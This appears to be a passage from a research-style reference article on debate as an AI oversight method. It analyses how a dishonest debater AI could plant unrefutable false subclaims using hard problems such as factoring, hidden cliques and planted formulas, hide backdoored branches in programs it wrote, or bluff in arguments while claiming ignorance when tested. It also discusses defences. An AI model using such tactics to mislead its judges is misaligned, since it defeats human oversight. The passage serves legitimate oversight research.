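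The subclaims also have to be consistent with one another. The figure of 1 in 1,024 assumes that they are independent, but equations tie the quantities in a physics problem together. If the ten subclaims were either all true or all false, the chance that none was false would be one half. Worse for the dishonest debater, a contradiction between two subclaims gives the opponent something to show the judge even if it can't tell which of them is false. Ten subclaims make 45 pairs that could contradict each other, and a thousand make almost 500,000. The dishonest debater writes out only one path through the tree, so it might try to keep contradictory claims on separate branches. Cross-examination makes this riskier, because the opponent can ask an earlier copy of the debater about a branch that the debate never visited. Cross-examination can't reveal the flaw in a consistent argument, but it makes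 arguments harder to improvise.

### Barnes's reassessment

Barnes later wrote, in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), that it was "definitely plausible" that her recipe doesn't work for arbitrary propositions, given "relatively weak assumptions about the structure of the debaters' knowledge". She didn't list the assumptions, but one would be enough: a debater who knows an answer can also quickly settle most of the claims that bear directly on it, as with the floating ice, which would leave few relevant coin tosses.

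She also thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have used the wrong tactics. They could have relied more on independent lines of evidence, so that a mistake in one wouldn't defeat the whole argument. This is plausible for the icebergs, where a physicist can explain the answer in two or three sentences. The honest tree grew past 20 nodes because the judge might not accept those sentences. In one part, the honest debater would have needed to go back and discuss all the forces on the iceberg, including its slight buoyancy in air.

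One of the two broad hopes in her comment is that the problem rarely comes up in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to build or because an honest debater usually has a compact, stable argument (one that small errors can't overturn). Later experiments haven't settled whether the problem is rare. Irving replied that they had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem".

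The other hope is for a protocol that can check whether a debate follows the debaters' own understanding, so that they would know which branch contained any flaw. Her example is a primality proof, where the debaters have mathematical concepts that let them quickly judge whether a lemma is right. Such a protocol would probably have to use information about how human judgement works, since Li and colleagues proved in 2026 that their own protocol is about as efficient as possible among those that treat human judgement as a black box.

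### Knowledge without a short justification

Barnes thought it was easy to find cases where the debaters know something but have no compact, stable argument for it. Her example, which she credits to Christiano, comes from *unsupervised translation as a safety problem*. A language model trains on large amounts of English and Klingon, with no translations between them and no bilingual speakers to ask. It becomes fluent in both, so in some sense it should be able to translate.

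Suppose one debater says that "qapla" means "great success" and the other says "minor success". They can quote phrases that contain the word, but each phrase is only weak evidence. To interpret it, they also have to agree on what the other words mean, which may be just as hard. The model may not even be able to reproduce the phrases, just as people who speak Spanish and English can translate a word without remembering the sentences they learned it from.

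Expert judgement in physics can have the same character. Barnes asked Filan to imagine a debater who has found that thinking about energy solves a certain kind of problem more often than thinking about forces, and who has no other reason for preferring it. In principle, the debater could claim a success rate for each half of its training data and invite the opponent to challenge one of them. But an efficient learner keeps the habit without remembering the examples behind it, so neither side could say which half was wrong. The honest debater's argument is then a huge tree whose leaves are training examples that nobody remembers, and a dishonest debater can assert a different success rate without any effort.

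Lying about such things isn't always easy, though. According to the comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, translation is among the worst cases for debate, but a liar probably couldn't go for long without contradicting itself. How long it could go probably depends on the lie. A debater who says that "qapla" means "failure" will soon have to explain why Klingons shout it after winning battles, and then mistranslate "winning" as well. A debater who only mistranslates "great" as "minor" has much less to keep consistent.

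## What does it cost to plant a flaw on purpose?

A dishonest debater who follows Barnes and Christiano's recipe has to search for subclaims that its opponent can't settle, and it often doesn't know which of its own assertions are false. Cryptographers avoid this search by choosing an answer first and then building a hard problem from it, so they already know the solution.

### One-way functions

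Their basic tool is the one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical inputs. Formally, a function f from bit strings to bit strings is one-way if it meets two conditions. First, a polynomial-time algorithm computes f(x) for every x. Second, for every randomized polynomial-time algorithm A and every constant c,

Pr[ f(A(n, f(x))) = f(x) ] < 1/n^c

for all large enough n, where x is a random string of n bits and A's running time is polynomial in n.

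Someone picks x at random and shows A only the output f(x). A succeeds if it finds any input with that output, even if it isn't x. Even so, its chance of success must shrink faster than one over any fixed power of n.

Given a one-way function f, anyone can easily create a hard problem with a known solution by picking x, publishing f(x), and asking for an input that produces it. Conversely, suppose a procedure turns random bits into a hard problem and its solution. The function from those bits to the problem alone must be one-way, because anyone who inverted it could rerun the procedure and read off a solution. Theorists call such a problem a planted instance. The hidden solution is a trapdoor, secret information that makes the problem easy for whoever holds it.

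Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP could be true even if one-way functions don't exist. In one of the five possible worlds that the theorist Russell Impagliazzo described, typical problems are hard, but nobody can generate hard problems along with their solutions.

### Two primes

To make a number like RSA-2048, someone tests random odd numbers with 1,024 binary digits until they find two primes, then multiplies them. About one in 355 is prime, so this takes around 700 quick tests. A laptop does it in well under a second.

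Undoing the multiplication is much harder. In September 2026 Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude to adapt existing factoring software for graphics processors, and factored a challenge number with 896 binary digits. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that this took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. The fastest published method for factoring numbers this large on ordinary computers is the number field sieve. By the usual formula for its running time, factoring RSA-2048 would take about 35 billion times as much work, or roughly a trillion GPU-years.

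That is an extrapolation from known methods, which are improving. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that the 896-bit record came 16 days after the previous one, but still considers RSA-2048 out of reach of classical computers. Kovacs (2026) also reports, in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

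In early December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but the statement did not name the systems. The US National Security Agency had already told the operators of its national security systems to speed up their move to newer encryption. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that the main problem was with 256-bit elliptic curves, another common basis for encryption, and that RSA might do as a stopgap. But Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. The conjecture that factoring is hard therefore looks somewhat shakier than it did a year ago.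 A dishonest debater would still have to do a known amount of work to plant the flaw, even though finding the factors could become easier.

### A hidden clique

Fortnow's 300 mutual friends form what graph theorists call a clique. To plant one, you take n people and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide whether they are friends. Then you pick k people at random and make them all friends with one another.

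*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) explains when a planted clique is hard to find. Without planting, the largest clique among n people almost certainly has about 2 log₂ n members, or about 40 for a million people. If a planted clique has k members and k is larger than this, checking every group of k people would reveal it. But nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that finds it unless k is at least proportional to √n. The usual conjecture is that none exists if k is at most n^(1/2−ε) for some fixed ε > 0.

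Suppose n is a million and k is 100. The planter adds about 2,500 friendships to a network that already has 250 billion. Each member of the clique gains about 50 friends, but the number of friends a person has by chance typically varies by about 500 either way, so counting friends doesn't reveal the clique. The claim that the network contains no group of 100 mutual friends is false, but it looks true because it is true of almost every network made by tossing coins.

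At this size, finding the flaw takes a lot of computation but isn't hopeless. Kunisky and Mao's bounds give a running time of about n^4.2 for a clique of this relative size, or 10²⁵ steps if we ignore smaller factors. Drawing the network took 5 × 10¹¹ coin tosses. The conjecture is that as n grows, with k at, say, n^(1/3), the ratio of search steps to coin tosses should eventually exceed any polynomial in n.

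*Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, 2026) bases its encryption scheme on a more precise version. It assumes that, for some constants α between 0 and 1 and δ below 1/2, no algorithm of size n^O(log^α n) can tell a network with a planted clique of n^δ people from an ordinary one much better than chance. Here, "much better than chance" means that the algorithm's rates of answering "planted" on the two kinds of network differ by more than 1/3. The evidence is decades of failed attempts to find such an algorithm, plus proofs that several restricted types of algorithm can't succeed. The paper also cites a recent proof that detecting the clique is as hard as finding it.

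### A hidden solution to a formula

The third recipe uses logical formulas made of clauses. Each clause joins k variables, some of them negated, with "or", as in "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". The formula is satisfied if every clause is true. The obvious way to plant a solution, given in *Algorithmic barriers from phase transitions* (2008), is to choose a random true-or-false value for each variable, draw random clauses that these values satisfy, and output the formula.

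This version leaks the solution. With three variables per clause, there are eight ways to place the negations, and the secret values satisfy seven of them. A given entry in the clause is true in four of those seven. So a variable whose secret value is "true" appears without a negation 4/7 of the time, and anyone can recover its value by counting how often it is negated. *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* (2026) notes that a majority vote of this kind solves such formulas in linear time.

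A careful planter removes this bias by leaving out clauses whose three entries are all true, so that each entry is true exactly half the time. But any two entries in a clause then disagree two thirds of the time, which is also a clue. Longer clauses let the planter confine the clues to larger groups of entries. If every clause has an odd number of true entries, no small group contains a clue, but the formula becomes a system of linear equations that a computer can solve quickly.

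The difficulty of finding a planted solution also depends on the number of clauses. Feldman, Perkins and Vempala (2013), in *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions*, point out that with n variables and k variables per clause, about n log n clauses are enough to make the planted solution the only one. For some ways of choosing clauses, though, the best efficient algorithms they know of need about n^(k/2) clauses to find it. With 10,000 variables and six per clause, these figures are roughly 100,000 and a trillion, ignoring constants. The planter can use any number of clauses in between and needs only a few steps for each.

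A solver can use fewer clauses within this range if it runs longer. *Solving Random Planted CSPs below the n^{k/2} Threshold* (2025) gives an algorithm that needs about n(n/ℓ)^(k/2−1) clauses and runs in time n^O(ℓ), for a value of ℓ that the solver chooses. In the example, setting ℓ = 100 reduces the trillion clauses to 100 million, but the running time becomes n^O(100).

Each of the three recipes relies on a conjecture about a particular way of generating problems, and a small change to that method can make the conjecture fail. Ghosal and colleagues mention an encryption scheme, based on a clique in a modified random network, that other researchers later broke with a polynomial-time attack. They also note that it is difficult to build public-key encryption from planted problems, because the secret has to decrypt every message that strangers encrypt. One-way functions need much less structure.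 A dishonest debater has no messages to decrypt, so it can choose from the larger set of problems that are suitable for one-way functions.

### Who sets the question

In cryptography, the person who needs a problem to be hard gets to choose it. The owner of an RSA key picks the primes, and an eavesdropper has to work from their product. A dishonest debater would benefit from the same choice, but in a debate the user sets the question. If the user asks whether a bridge will hold, the debater can't switch to a question about factoring a large number.

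Disguising one problem as another doesn't get around this. Computer scientists know how to translate a formula into a school timetabling problem that has a solution exactly when the formula does. A planter who invents the school can therefore hide a planted formula in its timetable. If the user brings a real school, the debater has to translate its timetable into a formula instead. That formula has a solution only if the timetable does, so the debater can't plant one.

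The debater has more freedom when the question is about something it made. Suppose it wrote a program, and the user asks whether the program ever deletes files. The debater could have included a branch that deletes files only if the input contains a factor of some large number N. Its claim that no input triggers the branch is false and directly relevant, but the opponent can't feasibly refute it by finding such an input. Backdoors in machine-learning models pose the same danger. The opponent would do better to ask why the program contains such a branch at all.

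### Attaching a planted falsehood to an unrelated claim

The following illustration is this reference's own and doesn't come from the debate literature. Let X be the false claim that the water level rises when the ice cube with the air bubble melts. The dishonest debater picks two large random primes, one ending in 3 and the other in 7, and multiplies them to get a number N that ends in 1. It then makes two assertions:

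- **Y:** neither prime factor of N ends in 7.
- **If Y, then X.**

The opponent can't tell that Y is false. When the product N of two large random primes ends in 1, the primes end in 3 and 7 about half the time, as in 221 = 13 × 17. Otherwise they both end in 1 or both end in 9, as in 341 = 11 × 31. Nobody knows a faster way to distinguish these cases than factoring N.

As in the example with a distant digit of pi, "if Y, then X" counts as true in formal logic because Y is false. But here the debater knows which of its two assertions is false, because it put the whole falsehood in Y.

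If the opponent challenges Y, the debate goes like the one about RSA-2048, except that the dishonest debater claims only that each interval contains no prime factor ending in 7. The opponent is even worse off here, because no quick test shows that Y is false. The opponent can say only that Y has a 50% chance of being true.

Now suppose the opponent challenges "if Y, then X". The dishonest debater's only valid defence is that Y is false, which it can prove by producing the factor that ends in 7. If the judge reads only the last exchange and the winner of that exchange wins the debate, the debater wins by refuting its own premise. The rules therefore have to stop a debater from defending one of its claims by denying another. The debater would then have to explain how the last digit of a prime makes water rise, which it can't do.

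So the honest debater should challenge the connection rather than Y. Planting the falsehood took a fraction of a second, but the honest debater can refute the argument with one question, without factoring or finding the false statement about N.

A relevance rule would make this systematic. One version lets the opponent replace N with another number and ask whether the reasoning still works. If the opponent chooses 341, Y becomes a true statement that the judge can check. Any reasoning that still works would then derive X from that true statement, so the debaters would again be arguing about ice. If the debater insists that the reasoning works only for N, it has to explain what is special about N, which is only the factor it is hiding.

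Cross-examination, which Barnes and colleagues added to their debates, makes this harder to evade. The opponent can ask a saved copy of the debater whether the second assertion would also hold for 341. Questioning wouldn't necessarily reveal the factors, since the debater could have erased them after the multiplication and kept only the knowledge that Y is false. But an opponent with access to the debater's activations might still find that knowledge.

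The dishonest debater could try to disguise the gap with a long chain of plausible steps from N to the ice. If those steps work equally well for 341, at least one of them must be false, because they lead from a true statement to a false one. Even though nobody could find the planted falsehood, the debater then has to hide another false step in an argument about physics, which is the problem it was trying to avoid.

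A relevance rule still depends on a judge who can recognise relevance. That takes no expertise here, but it might take a lot in an unfamiliar field, because honest experts also rely on connections that look strange to outsiders. A strict judge would reject some of their true arguments.

### Planting problems to catch a bluff

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes that honest debaters can plant problems too, as a defence against an opponent that claims to know things it can't know. In the factoring debate, the honest debater can test its opponent's claims about intervals by multiplying two secret primes to get a new number, N′. It then asks a copy of its opponent that hasn't seen the debate whether N′ has a factor in a certain interval. If the copy says no and the interval contains one of the secret primes, the honest debater shows that prime to the judge, who can check with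 one division that it is a factor of N′.

The honest debater can't find the flaw in the original argument, so it gets its opponent to make the same kind of false claim about a problem whose answer the honest debater knows. This takes about as much computation as generating an RSA key.

The defence works only under two conditions:

1. The honest debater can generate problems of the relevant kind together with a trapdoor that lets it answer them, even though neither debater could otherwise do so.
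2. The opponent can't distinguish these problems from the ones that really come up in the debate.

For example, if the honest debater chose its primes in an unusual way, the copy might notice and admit ignorance only on the planted problems.

The second condition also matters for fairness. Suppose N is prime, and an honest debater knows from a primality test that none of the intervals contains a factor. A dishonest opponent could plant a composite N′ and ask about N′ instead. The honest debater wouldn't know the answer, but this wouldn't count against it, because a quick test shows that N′, unlike N, is composite.

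### Where planting is as hard as solving

Some hard problems don't allow planting. The counterexample in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input into a fixed number of bits in a way nobody can feasibly predict or reverse. In a proof-of-work problem, the solver gets a random string x and has to find a string w that, when hashed together with x, gives a fixed target such as all zeros. Anyone can check a proposed w with a single hash.

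To plant a solution, the honest debater would need a pair x and w that produces the target output, and the only known way to find one is to try pairs until one works. For a 256-bit output, that takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, as many as solving the problem would, so the first condition fails.

Planting is easy if the problem specifies the target as well as x. The planter picks x and w at random, hashes them, and announces the result as the target. This takes one hash, while a solver who sees only x and the target still needs about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. To anyone who doesn't know w, the target looks like a random string.

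The planter can choose a solution first and then adjust the problem to fit it, for example by adding friendships to create a clique or by placing negations so that its secret values satisfy a formula. It can't do this when the target is fixed.

A dishonest debater can use problems with a fixed target without planting anything, which makes them awkward for debate. If w also has 256 bits, about 63% of strings x have at least one w that hits the target. The statement "no w works for this x" is therefore close to a coin toss that neither side can settle, which is the kind of subclaim that Barnes and Christiano's recipe requires. The dishonest debater only has to write down a random x, while an honest debater would have to compute 2²⁵⁶ hashes to check the statement. The dishonest debater would still have to make the statement relevant, as with N and the ice.

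*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also considers a restriction that would guarantee that planting is easy. Each problem is represented as a checking program that accepts some proposed solutions and rejects others. The restriction is that whenever a program can come up in debate, the opposite program, which accepts what the first one rejects, is equally likely to come up. The honest debater can then plant by picking any program and any proposed solution. If the program accepts the solution, the debater uses that program, and if not, the debater uses the opposite one.

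The opposite of an easy problem can be very hard. Navigation software can quickly determine whether there is a route between two points on a map that is at most a certain length. Reversing the length check turns this into the problem of determining whether there is a longer route that visits no point twice. This is the longest-path problem, which is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Under the restriction, a debater that can find short routes would also have to find long ones, which is more than any realistic debater could do.

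### "I don't know"

A commenter on the post raised the simpler objection that the copy could just answer "I don't know". It may be unable to tell N′ from N, but it can tell whether it is being asked a standalone question or writing an argument. A dishonest debater could therefore learn to bluff in its arguments but say it doesn't know when tested.

Under the proposed rules, the honest debater may continue the debate on the planted problem if the copy claims to know the answer. But the copy can say that it doesn't know, and the honest debater then has to go back and challenge a step of the original argument, where it was already stuck.

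Counting "I don't know" against the debater could also penalize honest debaters, because they too meet problems they can't solve, and a dishonest opponent could plant harder ones than any in the argument under debate. The reply to this objection was that the protocol would need a proof that the planted problems and the original ones have related difficulty. Repeated answers of "I don't know" on the planted problems would then be evidence that the debater couldn't reliably answer the original ones either. Related difficulty is plausible in the factoring debate, since both numbers are products of random primes. For arguments about bridges or physics, nobody knew how to state a useful version of this assumption, and the researchers turned to a different protocol.

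## Are hard-to-refute arguments common, or merely possible?

Hidden factors, cliques and solutions to formulas show that a debater can make a false statement that is infeasible to refute, but not how often a debate will contain one. A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on at least some inputs. It is hard on average, for a particular way of drawing inputs at random, if every efficient algorithm fails on a noticeable share of them. P ≠ NP concerns only the worst case, so it could be true even if an honest debater could almost always refute false statements.

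A problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy on random inputs. One example is deciding whether everyone in a social network can be given one of three colours so that no two friends share a colour. This problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything else in NP. If a separate coin toss decides whether each pair of people are friends, any four people have a 1 in 64 chance of all being friends with one another. In a large network of this kind, a program that tests random groups of four will almost certainly find four mutual friends within a thousand tries, which proves that three colours aren't enough because those four people each need a different colour.

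### Who chooses the questions

A debater trained on typical questions only has to handle questions like those. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, doubt that any AI will solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems. When a system seems to do so, as AlphaFold does in predicting the shapes of proteins, they think it has probably learned something about the instances that nature produces. An honest debater with that sort of knowledge could find flaws that no general method would find.

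Fortnow makes a similar observation in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Optiland is his name for a world that has most of the practical benefits of P = NP but where cryptography still works. He thinks we are running out of real-world problems that would need P = NP, apart from breaking codes, which people deliberately design to be hard.

The dishonest debater writes the subclaims, so it can choose unusual ones even when the user asks an ordinary question that nobody designed to be hard, such as the one about the melting ice cube. Whether a debater can produce hard subclaims with little computation therefore matters more than whether typical questions are easy. The suitable theoretical notion is a samplable distribution, which is any random source of inputs that a polynomial-time program can draw from.

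Obfuscated arguments could also do damage even if they are rare. Lechner and colleagues model debate as a learning problem in which the debaters must infer the judge's standards from verdicts. For any constant d above 1, they construct a case where a learner with perfect feedback makes at most d mistakes, but k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. In ordinary online learning, the number is close to k. The wrong verdicts in their model come from a fallible judge, but losing to an obfuscated argument misleads a debater in the same way.

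### Five possible worlds

*A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) describes five worlds, all still consistent with what theorists can prove. Portela (2016) defines each in one line in a talk with the same title. The last column of the table applies the five worlds to debate.

| World | What is true there | What a dishonest debater could do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | Very little, because an efficient opponent can find any flaw that the judge could quickly confirm |
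| Heuristica | Some NP problems are hard in the worst case, but all are easy on average for every samplable distribution | Find hard subclaims, but only with about as much work as the opponent needs to settle them |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions don't exist | Produce hard subclaims with little work, but without knowing the answers |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Plant hard subclaims and know the answers |
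| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | The same as in Minicrypt |

Impagliazzo illustrates the worlds with Professor Grouse, a teacher who wants to humiliate the young Gauss by setting a problem Gauss can't solve and then showing the class the answer. In Heuristica, Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss couldn't solve in a day, and a year to find one that Gauss couldn't solve in a month. Something close to the original hope for debate would hold in that world, because a debater would have to spend computing time to find each hard subclaim.

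Impagliazzo also describes, however, how a twofold gap between thinking up a problem and solving it can compound. Suppose each problem takes twice as long to solve as to think up, and each solution leads to the next problem. If the first problem took time T to think up, it takes 2T to solve. Reaching the second problem therefore takes 3T in total, and solving it takes 6T. The solving time triples at every step. Recursive debate could behave like this, because the dishonest debater writes each set of subclaims after its opponent has chosen one from the previous set. The time would grow by a factor of 729 after six levels and more than 500,000 after twelve.

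"Easy on average" can also mean either that an algorithm is always right but occasionally takes far too long, or that it is always fast but occasionally wrong. An honest debater that is occasionally slow can at least tell when it is stuck. One that is occasionally wrong may confidently choose a branch with no flaw in it, and under the classic rules it then loses.

Nobody has ruled out Heuristica. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies the question for the polynomial hierarchy, the class of problems that take the form "there is an x such that for every y there is a z ..." with some fixed number of alternations. A debate with a fixed number of rounds can settle these problems under optimal play. The best known result, proved by Hirahara in 2021, is that if all such problems are easy on average for every samplable distribution, then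 algorithms can solve every instance in time 2^O(n/log n). That is only slightly faster than brute force and much slower than polynomial time.

Goldberg and colleagues prove that closing this gap is equivalent to solving a problem about data compression. The problem is how precisely one can estimate the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. They also show that no proof can solve this problem if the proof would still hold when every algorithm could call an arbitrary extra subroutine, as many standard proofs in complexity theory would.

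### Lying without knowing the answer

Impagliazzo considers Pessiland the worst of the five worlds. Grouse can easily set problems there that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't solve them either, so he can't fully humiliate Gauss. Problems that nobody can solve are also useless for cryptography, because they give a legitimate user no advantage over an eavesdropper.

A dishonest debater has no such difficulty, because it never has to show the answer. Suppose it draws 20 random instances of a problem that is hard on average and claims that none of them has a solution. If each instance has a solution about half the time, the claim has about a one in a million chance of being true. To refute it, the opponent must find a solution to one of the instances, which is infeasible. The debater can defend each part of the claim by dividing the possible solutions into ranges, as in the factoring debate.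 It only has to draw the 20 instances and write a few lines per round, and it never learns which parts of the claim are false.

In Pessiland, a dishonest debater would even be better off not knowing where the flaw in its argument is. Suppose a debater uses an efficient program that produces an argument together with the location of its flaw. Because Pessiland has no one-way functions, an opponent who knows the program can almost always invert it and find a flaw, as with any planted instance. This doesn't work against a debater that never knew the location.

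In Pessiland, where some problems are hard on average but one-way functions don't exist, honest debaters would lose a defence against bluffing. The test for bluffing in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* requires them to generate hard problems along with the solutions, which nobody can do there. Even if one-way functions exist, there can be a particular problem for which nobody can do this, and the proof-of-work problem with a fixed target is an example.

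Impagliazzo describes a method that would work in Pessiland for learning to imitate an unknown program by watching its inputs and outputs. An honest debater could use it to predict what its opponent will claim. But predicting that the opponent will deny that an instance has a solution doesn't help the debater find one.

A dishonest debater needs only problems that are hard on average and easy to generate, not one-way functions, but it must still connect those problems to the question. If the question is about melting ice, a judge can reject twenty unsolved puzzles as irrelevant. The argument is dangerous only if hard instances arise among claims that are already relevant, and theory offers little help in determining whether they do. *Average-Case Complexity*, a survey by Bogdanov and Trevisan, acknowledges that researchers had not yet found the right techniques for applying the theory to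 natural problems and distributions.

### Tailoring the argument to one opponent

A debater only needs a problem that its opponent can't solve, not one that nobody can. When a model trains against a copy of itself, each side in effect has the other's program. *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case Then It Is Easy to Find Their Hard Instances* (Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma, 2005) shows how to use such knowledge.

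SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula has a solution. If P ≠ NP, then for any deterministic polynomial-time program that tries to decide SAT, there is a polynomial-time procedure that takes a number n and outputs at most three formulas. For infinitely many n, the program gives the wrong answer on at least one of them. A version for randomized programs needs the stronger assumption that randomized polynomial-time algorithms can't solve every problem in NP.

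The procedure makes A look for its own mistakes:

1. Turn A into a program that searches for solutions. Ask A whether a formula has a solution. If A says yes, set the first variable to "true" and ask again about what is left, then try "false", and continue with whichever version A accepts. If A is always right, this ends with a solution.
2. Write a formula Φ that has a solution exactly when some solvable formula of length n defeats this search. This is possible because A's computation is a series of simple steps that a formula can describe.
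3. Run the search on Φ.

If A answers "no" on Φ, it is wrong whenever there is a solvable formula on which the search fails, and P ≠ NP guarantees such a formula for infinitely many n. If A answers "yes" but the search for a solution to Φ gets stuck, then A has accepted a formula and rejected both ways of setting its next variable, so at least one of those three answers is wrong. If the search succeeds, the solution to Φ encodes a solvable formula on which the search fails. Running the search on that formula gives either a wrong "no" or three contradictory answers.

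Suppose A needs about m² steps for a formula of length m. The search may call A about m times, so it takes about m³ steps. Φ has to describe the search on formulas of length n, so its length is about n³, and running the search on Φ takes about n⁹ steps. For n = 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, A takes 10,000 steps to answer a question about a formula of length n, but finding a formula it gets wrong can take 10¹⁸ steps.

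A dishonest debater with the same computing budget as its opponent can't do that, because it can simulate the opponent only about once. One simulation would be enough if A just output that Φ has no solution and that answer were wrong, since the debater could then present Φ and claim the same. But the debater couldn't tell whether A's answer was correct. The guarantee also holds for infinitely many values of n but not necessarily for all of them. Those values might be extremely far apart, so the guarantee may not apply to any formula short enough to use.

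The n⁹ figure is for this particular procedure, and a cleverer search might find mistakes with less work. A model that has played millions of debates against copies of itself during training may also have learned where they tend to fail, and it can reuse that knowledge in later debates without repeating the search. But its opponent learns from the same training debates, so a weakness may not last long.

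In *Hard Instances for Satisfiability and Quasi-one-way Functions* (2010), Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan strengthened the result so that the procedure also outputs a solution that proves A wrong. If an opponent claimed to have a fast method for settling every formula, an honest debater could use the procedure to refute the claim with one counterexample.

Gutfreund and colleagues also constructed a single distribution that is hard for every polynomial-time program, but sampling from it takes more than polynomial time. Cryptography requires a fast generator of problems that remain hard even for solvers that run for much longer than the generator. No one has shown that the worst-case assumption alone implies that such a generator exists.

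### From the hardest case to the typical case

One way to bridge this gap would be to show that any algorithm that solves typical instances of an NP-complete problem can be used to solve all of them. A reduction might turn a difficult instance into several random-looking ones, run the algorithm on each, and combine the answers. P ≠ NP would then imply that typical instances are hard.

*On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2006) shows that if an NP-complete problem has a non-adaptive worst-case to average-case reduction, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level. A reduction is non-adaptive if it generates all its random-looking instances before receiving any answers. In terms of debate, the collapse would mean that three alternating statements could settle every question that any fixed number of rounds could settle under optimal play.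 Most theorists think the hierarchy doesn't collapse, so a proof that P ≠ NP probably won't yield hard typical instances through this kind of reduction. The result doesn't apply to adaptive reductions or to problems that aren't NP-complete.

For lattice problems, the existence of hard instances can imply that random instances are hard too. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, made of all the whole-number combinations of some given vectors. Finding a short vector in a lattice seems to be very hard in hundreds of dimensions. *Generating Hard Instances of Lattice Problems* (Ajtai, 1996) proved that any algorithm that solves a noticeable share of the random instances of a certain problem can be turned into one that finds fairly short vectors in every lattice.

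In a version of the random problem, the input is a table of random numbers between 0 and q − 1. The task is to add some columns and subtract others, using at least one, so that every row comes to zero, where arithmetic wraps around at q as on a clock. Suppose the table has 500 rows and 10,001 columns, and q is 2²⁰. There are 2^10,001 ways to choose a set of columns but only 2^10,000 possible lists of row totals, so two different sets must have the same totals. Subtracting one set from the other gives a solution.

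A debater who claims that there is no solution is therefore wrong about every such table. But for suitable sizes, finding a solution in a typical table is at least as hard as finding fairly short vectors in the worst lattices. As in the factoring debate, everyone can see that the claim is false, but nobody can point to the flaw. Here, though, the evidence for hardness doesn't depend on assuming that the random tables are hard.

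Ajtai's theorem doesn't conflict with the obstacle that Bogdanov and Trevisan found, because it covers only approximate problems, where the vector found may be many times longer than the shortest one. There is good evidence that approximations this loose aren't NP-complete.

### What the results of 2026 changed

AI systems refuted several hardness assumptions in the autumn of 2026. The most famous was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT with three variables per clause, and states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's proof that this is false. For any fixed clause length, the new algorithm counts all the solutions of a formula with n variables and m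 clauses in time

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis separately, with an algorithm that an internal Claude model found.

The new bound still grows faster than any polynomial, so it doesn't close the gap between the work of building a flawed argument and the work of finding its flaw. The improvement also appears extremely slowly as the number of variables grows. With logarithms to base 2 and a hidden constant of 1, the exponent for 65,536 variables is 65,536, the same as for exhaustive search. It falls to half the number of variables only at 2²⁵⁶ variables, or about 10⁷⁷. The actual algorithm is worse at practical sizes. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer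 could store.

Translating other problems into 3-SAT often cancels the algorithm's speedup. Fortnow notes that the algorithm offers nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because the translation adds too many variables. The translation also adds too many in the factoring debate. A circuit that uses schoolbook multiplication on two numbers of 1,024 binary digits needs more than a million logic gates, and each gate becomes a variable. The formula above gives roughly 2 to the power of a million steps, while trying every candidate factor takes about 2¹⁰²⁴.

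The refutation of ETH removes the support for many other lower bounds. Theorists had used ETH to show, for example, that no algorithm could find a group of k mutual friends much faster than brute force in the worst case. Such claims may still be true, as Fortnow points out, but they need new arguments. The planted-clique conjecture is an assumption about random networks and was never a consequence of ETH.

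October's other refutations affected problems where the gap was already only polynomial. The 3SUM problem is to find three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero. A debater could hide such a triple in a long list and claim there is none. The opponent would need about n² steps to find it by the standard method, and theorists had conjectured that no algorithm could beat n² by more than a tiny factor. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduced the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For a million numbers, that saves about 1% of the work if we ignore constants.

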